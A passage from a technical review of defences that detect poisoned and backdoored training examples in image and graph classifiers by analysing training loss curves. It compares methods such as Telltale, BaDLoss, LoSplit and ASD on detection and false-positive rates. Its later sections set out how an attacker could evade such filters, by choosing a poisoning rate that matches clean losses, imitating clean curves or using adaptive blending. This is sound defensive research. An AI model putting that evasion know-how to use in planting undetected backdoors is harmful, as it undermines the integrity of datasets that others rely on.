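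The differences are too small to change the overall conclusion. The 95.52% comes from a chart of the Narcissus test, for which the text gives 96.00%. With 25 poisoned images, a single run can produce a rate of 96% but not 95.52%, so the chart may show an average over several runs.

### Telltale against two filters that use trusted examples

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two earlier filters. ASSET lowers the loss on trusted clean examples and then raises it on the whole dataset, which leaves the poisoned examples with a high loss. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces Confusion Training, which mixes in trusted examples with random labels so that the model can't learn the clean task and fits only the poison.

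| Backdoor in CIFAR-10 | Measure | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Detection rate | 90.72% | 12.00% | 95.52% |
| Narcissus | False positive rate | 1.46% | 8.31% | 0.61% |
| Source-specific | Detection rate | 73.38% | 96.80% | 97.55% |
| Source-specific | False positive rate | 37.52% | 2.35% | 0.45% |

Telltale had the best result in every row, although some gaps were narrow. On Narcissus, it detected about one more image out of 25 than ASSET did. On the source-specific backdoor, it detected barely more poison than Confusion Training but flagged far fewer clean images, about 220 compared with about 1,150 for Confusion Training.

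Telltale's larger advantage is that it needs no trusted data, whereas Qi and colleagues assume the defender has 250 to 2,000 clean examples for CIFAR-10. They expect the defender to collect these in-house, for example by taking and labelling photographs, which is easier for pictures of dogs than for medical scans.

### What each step contributes

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of Telltale and measured the effect on a backdoor that worked on every class of CIFAR-10.

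| Version | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Whole curve kept | 90.21% | 2.13% |
| No encoder | 85.17% | 35.30% |
| No Fourier transform | 83.30% | 40.10% |
| Neither encoder nor transform | 68.50% | 47.12% |

Clustering the truncated curves directly was only moderately better than chance, since a filter that flagged half the images at random would have a detection rate and a false positive rate of 50%. Keeping the early epochs reduced performance less than removing the encoder or the transform. The effect was greater on Narcissus, where detection fell from 96% to 84% and false positives rose from 0.61% to 4.34%.

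The false positive rates in the last three rows are hard to reconcile with the stated clustering radius of 5. For two curves of 28 losses, a distance of 5 corresponds to a difference of about 0.94 in every epoch, and most clean CIFAR-10 images have a loss near zero by those epochs. Nearly all the raw curves should therefore have fallen into one cluster, and the filter should have flagged very few images. The losses may have been rescaled or the radius changed for these tests, but the paper mentions neither, so the ablation doesn't show how well raw curves would cluster with a radius chosen for them.

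A suitable radius for a new dataset depends on the scale of the numbers, and a defender without known poisoned examples cannot directly check the choice.

### One reproduced result

No independent group appears to have repeated the full set of experiments. The artifact committee of NDSS, the security conference that published the paper, reproduced one result, for the source-specific backdoor. But the code repository supplies processed training records, so the committee could run the filter without retraining the backdoored network. Running the filter this way tests the encoder, the transform and the clustering, but not whether a new training run would produce equally distinctive curves. The paper also gives the poisoning rate for that result as 2% in the main text and 1% in the appendix.

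Members of the same team later used loss records and a Fourier transform to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an already trained model err (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *From Pixels to Trajectory*). This extends the method but doesn't test the earlier results on poisoned training data.

Harvey and ABCS, the two defences by Zhao and Wressnegger, also need no trusted examples, and neither does the method in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Telltale is meant to clean the dataset itself, whereas these defences are meant to train a clean model, and can do so even if they discard many clean examples or treat them as suspect.

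### Graph poisons that stand out early

A defence for graph data relies on the early epochs that Telltale discards. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's label might be the paper's field. A graph neural network classifies a node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours, which is called message passing.

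An attacker can poison a graph by attaching a small group of extra nodes to some training nodes and giving those training nodes the target label. Another attack, SPEAR, changes only node features and leaves the edges alone. RIGBD, a strong earlier defence, deletes random edges and looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RIGBD kept the success rate of attacks with extra nodes below 15%, but SPEAR still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and more than 89% of the time on most datasets.

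In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the network learns both kinds of poisoned node early, so their loss drops before that of clean nodes. But message passing then spreads the drop to nearby clean nodes, and the losses of the two groups start to overlap. Jin and colleagues argue that this makes the loss-based filters designed for images ineffective on graphs. A filter that uses losses from too late in training will confuse clean nodes with poisoned ones.

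Their method, LoSplit, tries to find the best moment:

1. Train for a limited number of early epochs and record every node's loss. LoSplit uses reverse cross-entropy, as Harvey does, because it widens the early gap.
2. Find the attacker's target class. Nodes with the same label usually have similar losses, but in the target class they split into smaller groups.
3. Rescale the losses within each epoch and choose the epoch at which the losses diverge most.
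4. Separate the poisoned nodes from the clean ones with a Gaussian mixture model.
5. Give the suspected nodes random labels and raise the network's loss on the attacker's label for them, while training normally on the other nodes.

A Gaussian mixture model treats the losses as a blend of bell curves and estimates the centre, width and share of each. It then gives every node a probability of belonging to each group. With two groups, the probability that a node with loss x is poisoned is

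P(poisoned | x) = a·g₁(x) / [a·g₁(x) + (1 − a)·g₂(x)]

where a is the share of nodes in the low-loss group, and g₁ and g₂ are the bell curves of the low-loss and high-loss groups. Suppose 10% of the nodes in a class belong to a group centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rest belong to a group centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A node with a loss of 0.30 would then have a 73% probability of being poisoned, and one with a loss of 0.35 only a 5% probability. The model sets this boundary from the data, so the defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate.

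Jin and colleagues tested LoSplit against SPEAR and three attacks that add nodes. They report much lower attack success rates, high clean accuracy and better overall performance than RIGBD. Removing any of the main components, including the choice of epoch, clearly weakened the defence. A moderate number of early epochs worked best, which fits their account of the drift. With too few epochs, the network may not have learned the trigger, and with too many, the gap in loss between clean and poisoned nodes narrows.

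Independent evidence is scarce here too. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own graph defence with four others, but not with LoSplit. Yang, Tang and colleagues agree that defences designed for images often fail on graphs because of message passing. Their defence measures how strongly each node affects its neighbours' predictions and how easily a network can reconstruct the node's features. Pan and colleagues' defence looks for nodes whose features don't match their surroundings. An earlier paper, *MADE* (2024), found that ordinary training-time defences isolate poison poorly on graphs. Its method also isolates poison by examining how similar neighbouring nodes are. None of these three defences uses the timing of the loss.

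### Early or late epochs

LoSplit and Telltale measure different things, so they can find different parts of training informative without contradicting each other. LoSplit selects nodes whose loss is lower than that of other nodes at a chosen moment. Telltale uses the pattern of losses across many late epochs and doesn't require the poisoned loss to be lower or higher. A network could learn a trigger early, giving poisoned examples a lower loss at first. The gap in average loss could then close as the network learns the clean examples, while the two groups' losses still fluctuate differently.

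The findings also come from different kinds of data. Late losses are unreliable on a graph because of drift that passes along its edges, and no such edges connect separate images. On images, Gao and colleagues found that source-specific and Narcissus poison often had a higher loss than clean images, so a filter that flags examples with low early loss would miss both. LoSplit also relies on poison having a low early loss, so it would probably fail against a graph poison that the network learned slowly.

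The early epochs may still contain signal, even though Telltale gets better results without them. Early losses differ greatly between ordinary examples, and these differences can hide a smaller difference that appears later. Suppose the losses of clean examples vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 over the first 92 epochs. Two clean curves would then typically be √(92 × 2 × 0.25) = 6.8 apart. A steady gap of 0.1 between poisoned and clean examples over the last 28 epochs would by itself produce a distance of only √(28 × 0.01) = 0.5.

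A fair comparison would test the early part of the loss curve, the late part and the whole curve from the same training run. Gao and colleagues compared only the late part and the whole curve. BaDLoss logs only the first 30% of the planned epochs and removed much of the poison in most of its tests, so early losses on images do carry some information. But it used trusted examples to identify which early differences were ordinary.

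The late signal may arise because the losses of poisoned examples rise and fall together. An update that weakens the model's link between the trigger and the target class should raise the loss on every image that carries the trigger, and the next few updates should lower it again. Clean images share no single feature like the trigger. Shared timing would also explain why phase improved Telltale's results. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an earlier defence looks for shared changes directly.

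### Examples that influence one another

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied models that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Such a model predicts a label for each unlabelled example and then trains on its own predictions. Because nobody checks the unlabelled data, it is cheap to collect and easy to poison.

In Carlini's attack, the attacker wants the model to assign a chosen image x* to the wrong class. The attacker takes a correctly labelled image x′ from that class and adds a series of unlabelled blends of the two:

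x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx*

with α rising from 0 to 1. The model gives the first blend the label of x′, because the two images are the same. It then gives that label to the next blend, which looks almost identical, and continues along the series until it reaches x*. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was often enough. More accurate learning methods were easier to attack, since they are better at spreading labels between similar images.

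Unlabelled examples have no recorded label, so the defender can't log an ordinary loss. Carlini instead records the model's full list of class probabilities for each example after every epoch. If example u influences example v, a change in the prediction for u should lead to a similar change for v one epoch later. Let f_e(u) be the prediction for u after epoch e, and let

∂f_e(u) = f_{e+1}(u) − f_e(u)

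be its change over the next epoch. The changes from epoch a to epoch b, followed by the prediction at epoch b, form the list

μ^(a,b)(u) = [∂f_a(u), ∂f_{a+1}(u), …, ∂f_{b−1}(u), f_b(u)]

For a run of K epochs, numbered from 0, the influence of u on v is

Influence(u, v) = ‖μ^(0,K−2)(u) − μ^(1,K−1)(v)‖²

The name is slightly confusing because a *low* value means a strong influence. The table gives the probability of "dog" in an invented example with two classes and five epochs.

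| Example | Epochs 0–4 | Influence of U on it |
|---|---|---|
| U | .1 .5 .8 .9 .9 | – |
| V | .1 .1 .5 .8 .9 | 0 |
| W | .1 .3 .4 .7 .9 | 0.20 |

V repeats every change in U one epoch later, so the value is 0. W also ends at 0.9 but follows a different path. The measure depends on direction, since the influence of V on U comes to 0.56. It cannot prove that U caused the change in V, because both might be following a third example.

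Carlini then averages the values for each example's five closest neighbours by this measure. The model's output for an ordinary image depends on many other images, so its changes can't be predicted closely from any single neighbour. The output for a blend depends mostly on other blends, so the blends form a tight group.

On CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images and 0.2% of the unlabelled images poisoned, the average was about 0.02 for clean images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned image. The scores also separated the two groups perfectly in further successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and with a second learning method. Results were similar with two to ten neighbours. When the attack failed to change the label of x*, the filter still found all the poison but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were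 near-duplicates of other images in the dataset, so removing them would do little harm to a model.

A simpler filter can find these blends by looking for groups of images with similar pixels. An attacker could avoid it by shifting the images slightly or changing their colours. The influence measure uses only predictions, so it doesn't depend on a good measure of visual similarity. But it requires a second training run, which doubles the training time, and comparing 50,000 images directly involves 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Finding neighbours among a billion images would require a faster method.

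The perfect separation applies to an attack that works only if the poisoned examples influence one another in sequence. Carlini did not test backdoors, whose examples all carry the attacker's label from the start and don't have to pass it along. Backdoor examples might still change together because they share a trigger, but comparing them within the same epoch would then be more suitable than using the formula's one-epoch delay. Carlini also calls the measure a simplistic approximation and expects future attacks to defeat it.

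Later filters measure how each example affects the model's parameters instead of its predictions. PoisonSpot, from 2025, tracks each example's effect on sensitive parameters during training, but in a test reported in *Checkerboard* (2026), its scores for 20 poisoned images overlapped with those for clean ones. GradSentry, the language-model filter by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't need a training log, but computing a separate gradient for every example can take a lot of memory.

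## Which clean examples are flagged by mistake, and how many?

Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in almost any dataset, so a filter can have a low false positive rate and still flag mostly clean examples. Its precision depends on the poisoning rate r, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f:

precision = rd / [rd + (1 − r)f]

The table applies this to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using the rates that Gao and colleagues published for Telltale, their filter based on late losses. BaDLoss always discards 40% of the data, and its rows show the best possible result, with a perfect ranking.

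| Filter and attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale, warped image | 5% | 2,433 | 104 | 96% |
| Telltale, patch | 1% | about 500 | 84 | 86% |
| Telltale, Narcissus | 0.05% | 24 | 305 | 7% |
| BaDLoss, seven attacks | about 8% | at most 4,000 | at least 16,000 | at most 20% |
| BaDLoss, one attack | 1% | at most 500 | at least 19,500 | at most 2.5% |

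In all three tests, Telltale flags under 1% of the clean images. Its precision still falls from 96% to 7%, mainly because the number of poisoned images shrinks from 2,500 to 25. To reach 50% precision on Narcissus, it could flag at most 24 clean images, a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

If a filter discards a fixed share of the data, its precision cannot exceed the poisoning rate divided by that share. A better ranking would remove more of the poison but could not raise this limit.

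Attack success after filtering doesn't show how many clean examples the filter discarded. Han and colleagues compared their filter, SAGE, with EPIC, which drops training images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Against a targeted clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, both filters reduced attack success from 95% to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images, 480 of them poisoned. EPIC removed about 20,200, of which 60 were poisoned, fewer than the roughly 200 expected in a random selection of that size.

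### When there is no poison to find

Gao and colleagues argue that attackers tamper with only a small fraction of real datasets. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible for a company that buys data from many contributors. The company doesn't know which deliveries an attacker has tampered with, so it has to check them all. Nearly all of them will be clean, and any example flagged in a clean delivery is a false alarm.

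The table shows how much of an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10 each filter flags. Gao and colleagues measured the first three rates, and the last follows from BaDLoss's fixed cut-off.

| Filter | Share flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale | 1.24% | 620 |
| Confusion Training | 6.59% | 3,295 |
| ASSET | 37.02% | 18,510 |
| BaDLoss | 40% | 20,000 |

Gao and colleagues attribute ASSET's high false positive rate to its assumption that the dataset is already poisoned. They call Confusion Training's rate negligible, but the 3,295 clean images it flagged equal about two-thirds of a CIFAR-10 class. Qi and colleagues, who designed Confusion Training, listed a low false positive rate among their goals.

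Telltale flagged more images in the clean dataset (620) than in the datasets poisoned by the patch attack (about 584) or Narcissus (about 329). A curator therefore can't tell from the number of flags whether an attack has taken place.

Suppose a company checks 200 deliveries of 50,000 images each, and in two of them 1% of the images are patch-poisoned. At the published rates, Telltale would flag about 1,000 poisoned images and 123,000 clean ones. Its precision would be 0.8% over all the deliveries, compared with 86% within the two poisoned ones.

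False alarms can also lead a curator to treat honest contributors as malicious, as Gao and colleagues warn. If 500 honest people each supply 100 images and Telltale flags 1.24% of the images at random, about 71% of the contributors will have at least one flagged image. The curator could instead look for people with unusually many flags, but real flags aren't random, and someone who photographs rare subjects might collect many.

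Mixing data sources can increase false alarms. *TraceGuard* reports that its filter for image-text pairs removed 5% of the clean pairs in CC3M, a collection of web images with captions. In an equal mixture of CC3M and two subsets of COCO, which has captions written by annotators, the filter removed 41.4% of the CC3M pairs but only 5.7% of those from COCO's validation set. Web captions match their images less closely than COCO's do, and the filter may have mistaken this for poisoning.

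Filters for language models also flag clean examples by mistake, to varying degrees. When Zhao and colleagues ran GradSentry on four unpoisoned fine-tuning datasets, it removed 2.8% of the examples on average. GraCeFul, an earlier gradient filter, removed far more from several of the datasets.

### Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Alex and colleagues found that BaDLoss mistakenly rejected a larger share of clean images from small classes than from large ones on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, with all the attacks present. In the largest tenth of the classes, which averaged 1,298 images each, it rejected 25.5% of the clean images. In the smallest tenth, which averaged 140, it rejected 52.5%. At those rates, a typical large class would keep about 967 images and a typical small one about 67, so the large class would go from about 9 times as large as the small one to about 15 times.

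Alex and colleagues suggest that small classes have erratic loss curves because the network trains on so few examples of them. A network also learns a rare sign late, as it does a trigger that appears in only a few images, because few other examples teach the same feature.

Other kinds of clean example resemble other poisons. The table summarises the likely overlaps, based on the learning patterns described in earlier sections.

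| Clean example | Usual training record | Poison with a similar record | Likely effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of its class | Low loss early, rarely forgotten | Common trigger that works on every class | Small if many similar examples remain |
| Rare | Loss falls late | Trigger at a low poisoning rate | Worse accuracy on similar inputs |
| Ambiguous | Probability fluctuates, often forgotten | Source-specific backdoor early in training | Worse accuracy near the class boundary |
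| Mislabelled | High loss until memorised | Dirty-label poison before the network learns the trigger | Often an improvement |

Clean examples that annotators mislabeled are especially similar to dirty-label poisons. Both have wrong labels, and until the network learns the trigger, the poison's label is no easier to fit than an annotator's mistake. Someone checking the flagged images can also find it hard to tell the two apart if the trigger is faint.

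Gao and colleagues examined the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged in two of their tests. The trained model misclassified 61 of the 104 flagged in the warped-image test and 67 of the 113 flagged in the test where each poisoned image had its own invisible pattern, about 59% in both. The model in the warped-image test misclassified only 6% of ordinary test images, so it made errors far more often on the wrongly flagged images.

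The paper concludes that most of the clean images Telltale flagged are similar to noise, because a model misclassified 59% of them. But a model can misclassify an image because the image is mislabeled or ambiguous, or because it shows something rare, and this test doesn't distinguish these causes. The model classified the other 41% correctly, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why Telltale flagged them.

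Telltale's false positive rate on GTSRB was only 0.18%, or about 70 of the roughly 39,000 training images in the full dataset. Gao and colleagues don't report rates by class, so these errors could be concentrated in one. Class sizes ranged from 250 to 2,250 images, and if all 70 came from the smallest class, it would lose more than a quarter of its images.

### What removal costs

Earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that late-learned and often-forgotten images can be more useful for training than randomly chosen ones. Alex and colleagues also cite research showing that removing data can disproportionately harm rare classes. But they report only overall accuracy for their own filter, which can hide such harm. If a class makes up 0.5% of the test images, a drop of 40 percentage points in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

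Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, provide more direct evidence that hard clean images matter. Their method, Adaptively Splitting Defense (ASD), trains on some images with their labels and on the rest without. Without the step that returns labels to hard clean images, ASD reached only about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With that step, it averaged 93.3% in the main tests, though most of those had a lower poisoning rate. Both versions kept the hard images in the training set, so the lower accuracy would come from the missing labels.

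*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) removed the 10% of a poisoned CC3M dataset with the highest outlier scores and retrained CLIP on the rest. Clean performance did not change significantly, which the paper takes as evidence that web data contains many noisy pairs. However, an average over many classes could hide losses on rare subjects.

Accuracy can fall after filtering for reasons other than the loss of useful examples. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a filter called Deep k-NN removed only about 225 of 50,000 images, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. SAGE removed four times as many images, and accuracy was about the same, at 89.9%. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy by almost five points, so a difference in how the models were trained seems a more likely cause.

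### Trusted examples from every class

Alex and colleagues did not test whether trusted examples from every class would make BaDLoss spare the rare ones, but Han and colleagues tested the idea with SAGE. SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when its trusted clean images were spread evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random.

The benefit appears smaller in the paper's main results. For the same attacks, about 350 to 500 clean images were removed with a balanced set, which is still at most a third of the number removed with a random set.

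The benefit might not carry over to BaDLoss. Spreading its 250 trusted examples over GTSRB's 43 classes would give each class five or six. But BaDLoss scores each example against its 50 nearest trusted curves, so at least 44 of those would come from other classes. A rare sign would score as ordinary only if its curve resembled those of other signs, perhaps other rare ones. Using fewer neighbours might help but would make the score noisier.

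Another option is to discard the same share of every class. This would protect rare classes but could let poison through, because a dirty-label attacker usually gives all the poisoned images one label. If a class contains 5,000 real images and 5,000 poisoned ones, discarding 40% of the class removes 4,000 images, so at least 1,000 poisoned ones remain.

### Human review of flagged examples

A person could check the flagged images and restore the clean ones, but whether this works depends on the attack. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that people were good at spotting poisons with changed labels, and much better than existing automated methods, though they still missed many. On poisons whose labels still fit, people did little better than chance and worse than most of the automated methods.

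For the patch attack in the first table, a reviewer would see about 500 images with wrong labels and 84 clean ones, and could safely restore most of the clean ones. Narcissus poisons are much harder to spot, because all 24 flagged ones have correct labels. If reviewers missed 86% of them, as Zeng and colleagues' annotators did with similar poisons, they would put about 21 back. The dataset would then contain about 22 of its 25 poisoned images, including the one that Telltale never flagged. Reviewers might do better if they knew that a filter had flagged an image, but Zeng and colleagues didn't measure this.

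Restoring only the images that look suspicious on few measures may not work well either, because clean examples can be unusual in several ways at once. *TraceGuard* ranks examples on six features. The filter removed 43.5% of the clean CC3M pairs that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of them, compared with 5% of all pairs.

### Keeping flagged examples without their labels

A dirty-label backdoor depends on the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A defender can therefore delete the labels of suspicious examples and keep the inputs for semi-supervised training, as in Carlini's experiments. The model can then still learn something about what the data looks like from a clean image flagged by mistake.

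ASD does this in three stages:

1. Begin with ten trusted images per class as a clean pool, and slowly add the images with the lowest loss in each class. Train on the clean pool with labels and on all the other images without them.
2. After 60 epochs, fill the clean pool with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. From epoch 90, copy the model in each epoch and train the copy on the whole dataset with labels. Add the images whose loss falls least to the clean pool, then discard the copy.

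The third stage separates hard clean images from poisoned ones. Both have a high loss at this point, the poisoned images because the model has not trained on their labels. When a copy of the model is trained normally for one epoch, it learns the trigger, and its loss on poisoned images drops to almost zero, while its loss on hard clean images falls much less.

The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, averaged over six attacks. DBD, the earlier defence that treats poison as label noise, also keeps suspicious images but removes their labels. The ImageNet results are for a subset of the dataset.

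| Dataset | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2%, 99.4% | 88.7%, 2.1% | 91.5%, 17.0% | 93.3%, 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4%, 99.9% | 95.9%, 0.6% | 90.8%, 33.4% | 97.0%, 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 80.0%, 90.1% | 80.2%, 0.5% | 82.0%, 18.4% | 82.7%, 0.3% |

ASD lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. DBD's average attack success rates are high because some attacks succeeded completely. Gao, Bai and colleagues blame a stage in which DBD trains its last layer on all the labels, including the poisoned ones. The later comparison with ABCS included different attacks, and ASD did less well in it.

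ASD's third stage relies on the network learning poisoned images quickly. If the network learned one slowly, ASD could misclassify it as a hard clean image and restore its label. Deleting labels also does not prevent Carlini's attack on semi-supervised training, which the ASD tests did not include.

Shen and colleagues also build their defence around using hard clean examples, but without trusted images. ASD's trusted images can come from outside the dataset. When Gao, Bai and colleagues replaced its 100 starting images with 100 from ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 92% and attack success stayed below 4% for all four attacks tested.

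## Can a poisoned example look like a clean one on these statistics?

A poisoned example can look like a clean one in at least three ways. It may have a correct label and no trigger, which leaves little for the network to learn unusually fast or slowly. Its trigger may appear at a rate that makes the network learn it at an ordinary speed. Or an attacker may build the example to imitate clean training records.

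If poisoned and clean examples had identical distributions of these statistics, no cut-off would help, because any cut-off would remove the same share of each. BaDLoss discards 40% of the data, so it would remove 40% of the poisoned examples and leave the poisoning rate unchanged.

### Correct labels and no trigger

*MetaPoison*, a targeted clean-label attack, altered 500 dog pictures (1% of CIFAR-10). Networks trained from scratch on the altered dataset classified one chosen bird picture as a dog 72% of the time. The attack sometimes worked with a single altered picture.

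*MetaPoison* does not report the loss, confidence or forgetting counts of the altered pictures. The tests of BaDLoss, Telltale and ABCS used only attacks with triggers, so they don't show what those values would be either.

*MetaPoison* includes training curves for whole datasets, from 72 networks trained on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned. Training accuracy rose at the same rate in all three groups and reached 100% after about 50 epochs, and validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in each. The paper concludes that nobody could detect the poisoning from these curves.

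That is true of the averages, but individual poisoned images could still stand out. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 250 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. Even if the network got all of them wrong for ten epochs, training accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, which would be hard to see among 72 varying runs. At 5%, such a delay would probably be visible. The curves therefore make it unlikely that the network learns most of the poisoned images very late, but they don't rule out smaller differences.

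One curve, the network's loss on the chosen bird with its correct label, did separate the three groups clearly. The defender can't use it, because the bird is not in the training set and only the attacker knows which image to watch.

The altered pictures may have fairly ordinary records because their labels fit what they show, the changes are small, and they share no pattern that the network could use as a shortcut. But *MetaPoison* found that a trained network's internal representation placed the altered pictures somewhat towards the class of the chosen image. They might therefore look like ambiguous clean pictures, with slightly lower confidence and a few more forgetting events. A filter could then catch them only by also discarding many ambiguous clean pictures.

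The older frog-and-airplane attack may show up more clearly in these statistics when the victim adapts an existing network. That network initially represents the altered frog much like the airplane, so the frog's loss should start high and then fall. In a similar test, *MetaPoison*'s pictures did not end up close to the chosen image, so they may not show this high initial loss.

The closest available evidence is that EPIC caught fewer targeted clean-label poisons than random selection would have. SAGE, which does not use training records, caught nearly all of them, so these poisons are detectable by other means.

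### A poisoning rate that hides the trigger

If a network learns poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones at a low poisoning rate and faster at a high one, the two average losses should be close at some rate in between. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss may perform poorly if an attacker chooses such a rate. Zhao and Wressnegger measured part of this effect and found that lowering the poisoning rate narrowed the gap between the average clean and poisoned losses in the first epochs.

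The two-class calculation used earlier to compare learning speeds shows how close the match can be. The clean and poisoned margins start growing at the same speed when

rs² = 2(1 − 2r)

where r is the poisoning rate and s is the strength of the trigger relative to the natural feature. For s = 10, this gives a rate of about 1.9%, and both margins start growing at 0.48. They also stay equal for the rest of the run. As long as the margins are the same, every example has the same loss and pulls on the network equally hard, so neither group can get ahead.

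The trigger in this calculation is ten times as strong as the natural feature, yet the poisoned example has the same loss curve as a clean one. The backdoor also works fully, because the model assigns a test input with the trigger to the attacker's class by the same margin as it assigns a clean input to its own class.

In real networks, clean examples differ from one another, and so do poisoned ones, so two groups with the same average can still contain quite different curves. The averages may also cross at one epoch and then diverge, as Alex and colleagues saw with Narcissus.

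An attacker would also find the matching rate hard to predict, because it depends on how strongly the victim's network responds to the trigger. In the calculation, the rate is 6.9% for a response strength of 5 and 0.5% for a strength of 20. A defender could therefore log a second run with a different network, where the same poison might no longer look clean. How well BaDLoss removed random noise varied widely between networks, which is consistent with this idea.

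Telltale may be less exposed because it uses late fluctuations in the loss rather than its level. Its detection rate for a patch trigger hardly changed with the poisoning rate, but Gao and colleagues did not check whether the average curves met at any of the rates they tested.

### Attackers who imitate clean curves

Alex and colleagues say that BaDLoss performs well partly because no existing attack tries to imitate the loss curves of clean examples. They discuss an attacker who adjusts the trigger or the strength of the attack until the poisoned losses resemble clean ones, but did not build or test such an attack.

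Their main reply is that the attack would take too much computation, because the attacker would have to train a network, inspect the losses, change the poison and repeat this many times. They therefore call the attack "practically meaningless" for commercial purposes, and add that the optimisation itself would be difficult.

The cost argument is weak for small datasets. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 run took 1.47 hours on one consumer graphics card, so a hundred runs would take about six days. On Tiny-ImageNet, a hundred runs would take 38 days on one card, or less than a day on fifty. A well-funded attacker could afford either. The argument is stronger for models so expensive that even their developers train them only once.

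*MetaPoison* also shows that a problem of this general form can take less computation than expected. Researchers had considered it intractable to optimise poison through the full training of a deep network, but *MetaPoison* approximated the process well enough to produce 500 poisoned images in about six hours of graphics-card time. However, it aimed to change only one prediction, and matching a whole loss curve for hundreds of images is harder.

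The difficulty of the optimisation and the attacker's ignorance of the victim's settings are better reasons than cost to doubt that an attacker could make a poisoned example look clean. The attacker doesn't know which network the defender will use for the log or which examples the defender trusts, but this protects the defender only partly. *MetaPoison*'s images often worked on networks other than the one they were made for, though those made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. It is not known whether an imitated loss curve would carry over to another network.

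Zhao and Wressnegger tested an attacker who retrains repeatedly to choose which images to poison but doesn't change the trigger. The attacker looked for poisoned images with high cumulative entropy, which ABCS would misclassify as useful clean ones. After ten rounds of retraining, ABCS still reduced attack success from 100% to 1.5% for the blended trigger and from 96.3% to 2.4% for the warped image. Ranking the images only once, on clean data, worked slightly better against the filter, with success rates of 1.8% and 6.4%, so the extra computation didn't help the attacker here. The result may not extend to an attacker who can redesign the trigger.

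### A disguise built for a different detector

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale against adaptive blending, an attack designed to evade detection. Many filters assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal representation. Adaptive blending blurs that separation with cover images and partial triggers. Gao and colleagues report that it has evaded four filters based on internal representations, including Spectral Signatures.

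The test used CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned and another 0.3% as cover. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time without a filter.

| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 65.34% | 24.61% |
| Confusion Training | 93.45% | 4.90% |
| Telltale | 95.33% | 1.97% |

Telltale found about 143 of the 150 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 980 others, so roughly one in eight flagged images was poisoned. Its false positive rate was more than ten times the 0.17% it had for an ordinary patch. Some of the extra false positives may have been cover images, but flagging all 150 of those would account for only 0.3 percentage points of the rate.

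This is a good result against a difficult attack, but it does not show that Telltale resists an attacker who targets it. Adaptive blending was designed to hide the poison in the internal representation. Telltale uses the rise and fall of the loss instead, and the attack was not designed to make the poison's loss look like that of clean images.

Adaptive blending can defeat defences that rely on training behaviour, even though it was designed for a different purpose. Zhao and Wressnegger tested the attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, and the table gives its success after each defence. V&B uses a backdoored model to identify suspicious examples, then trains a clean model on the rest.

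| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 62.4% | 0.2% |
| DBD | 6.1% | 80.3% |
| Causal Backdoor Defense | 60.4% | 91.0% |
| V&B | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| Harvey | 75.4% | 96.7% |
| ABCS | 5.7% | 7.9% |

This is probably because cover images and partial triggers make the backdoor harder to learn, so the poison is no longer the easiest part of the data. The results also depend on the dataset. Anti-Backdoor Learning stopped the attack completely on traffic signs and failed on CIFAR-10, while DBD did the reverse.

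### Does hiding weaken the attack?

Several results suggest that concealing poisoned examples has drawbacks for the attacker. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, random labels made the network's updates for poisoned and clean images more alike, but they also weakened the backdoor.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) flags images based on how uncertain a model trained on the suspect data is about them and how badly their labels fit according to a separate CLIP model. Its adaptive test used a clean-label attack with a deliberately weakened trigger. The defence failed to flag many of the poisoned images, mostly those with the faintest triggers, but it flagged most of those with strong triggers.

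Some poisoned images look clean because the attack failed on them. In the test where each poisoned image had its own invisible pattern, Telltale missed 14 poisoned images, and the backdoored model did not assign nine of those 14 to the attacker's class.

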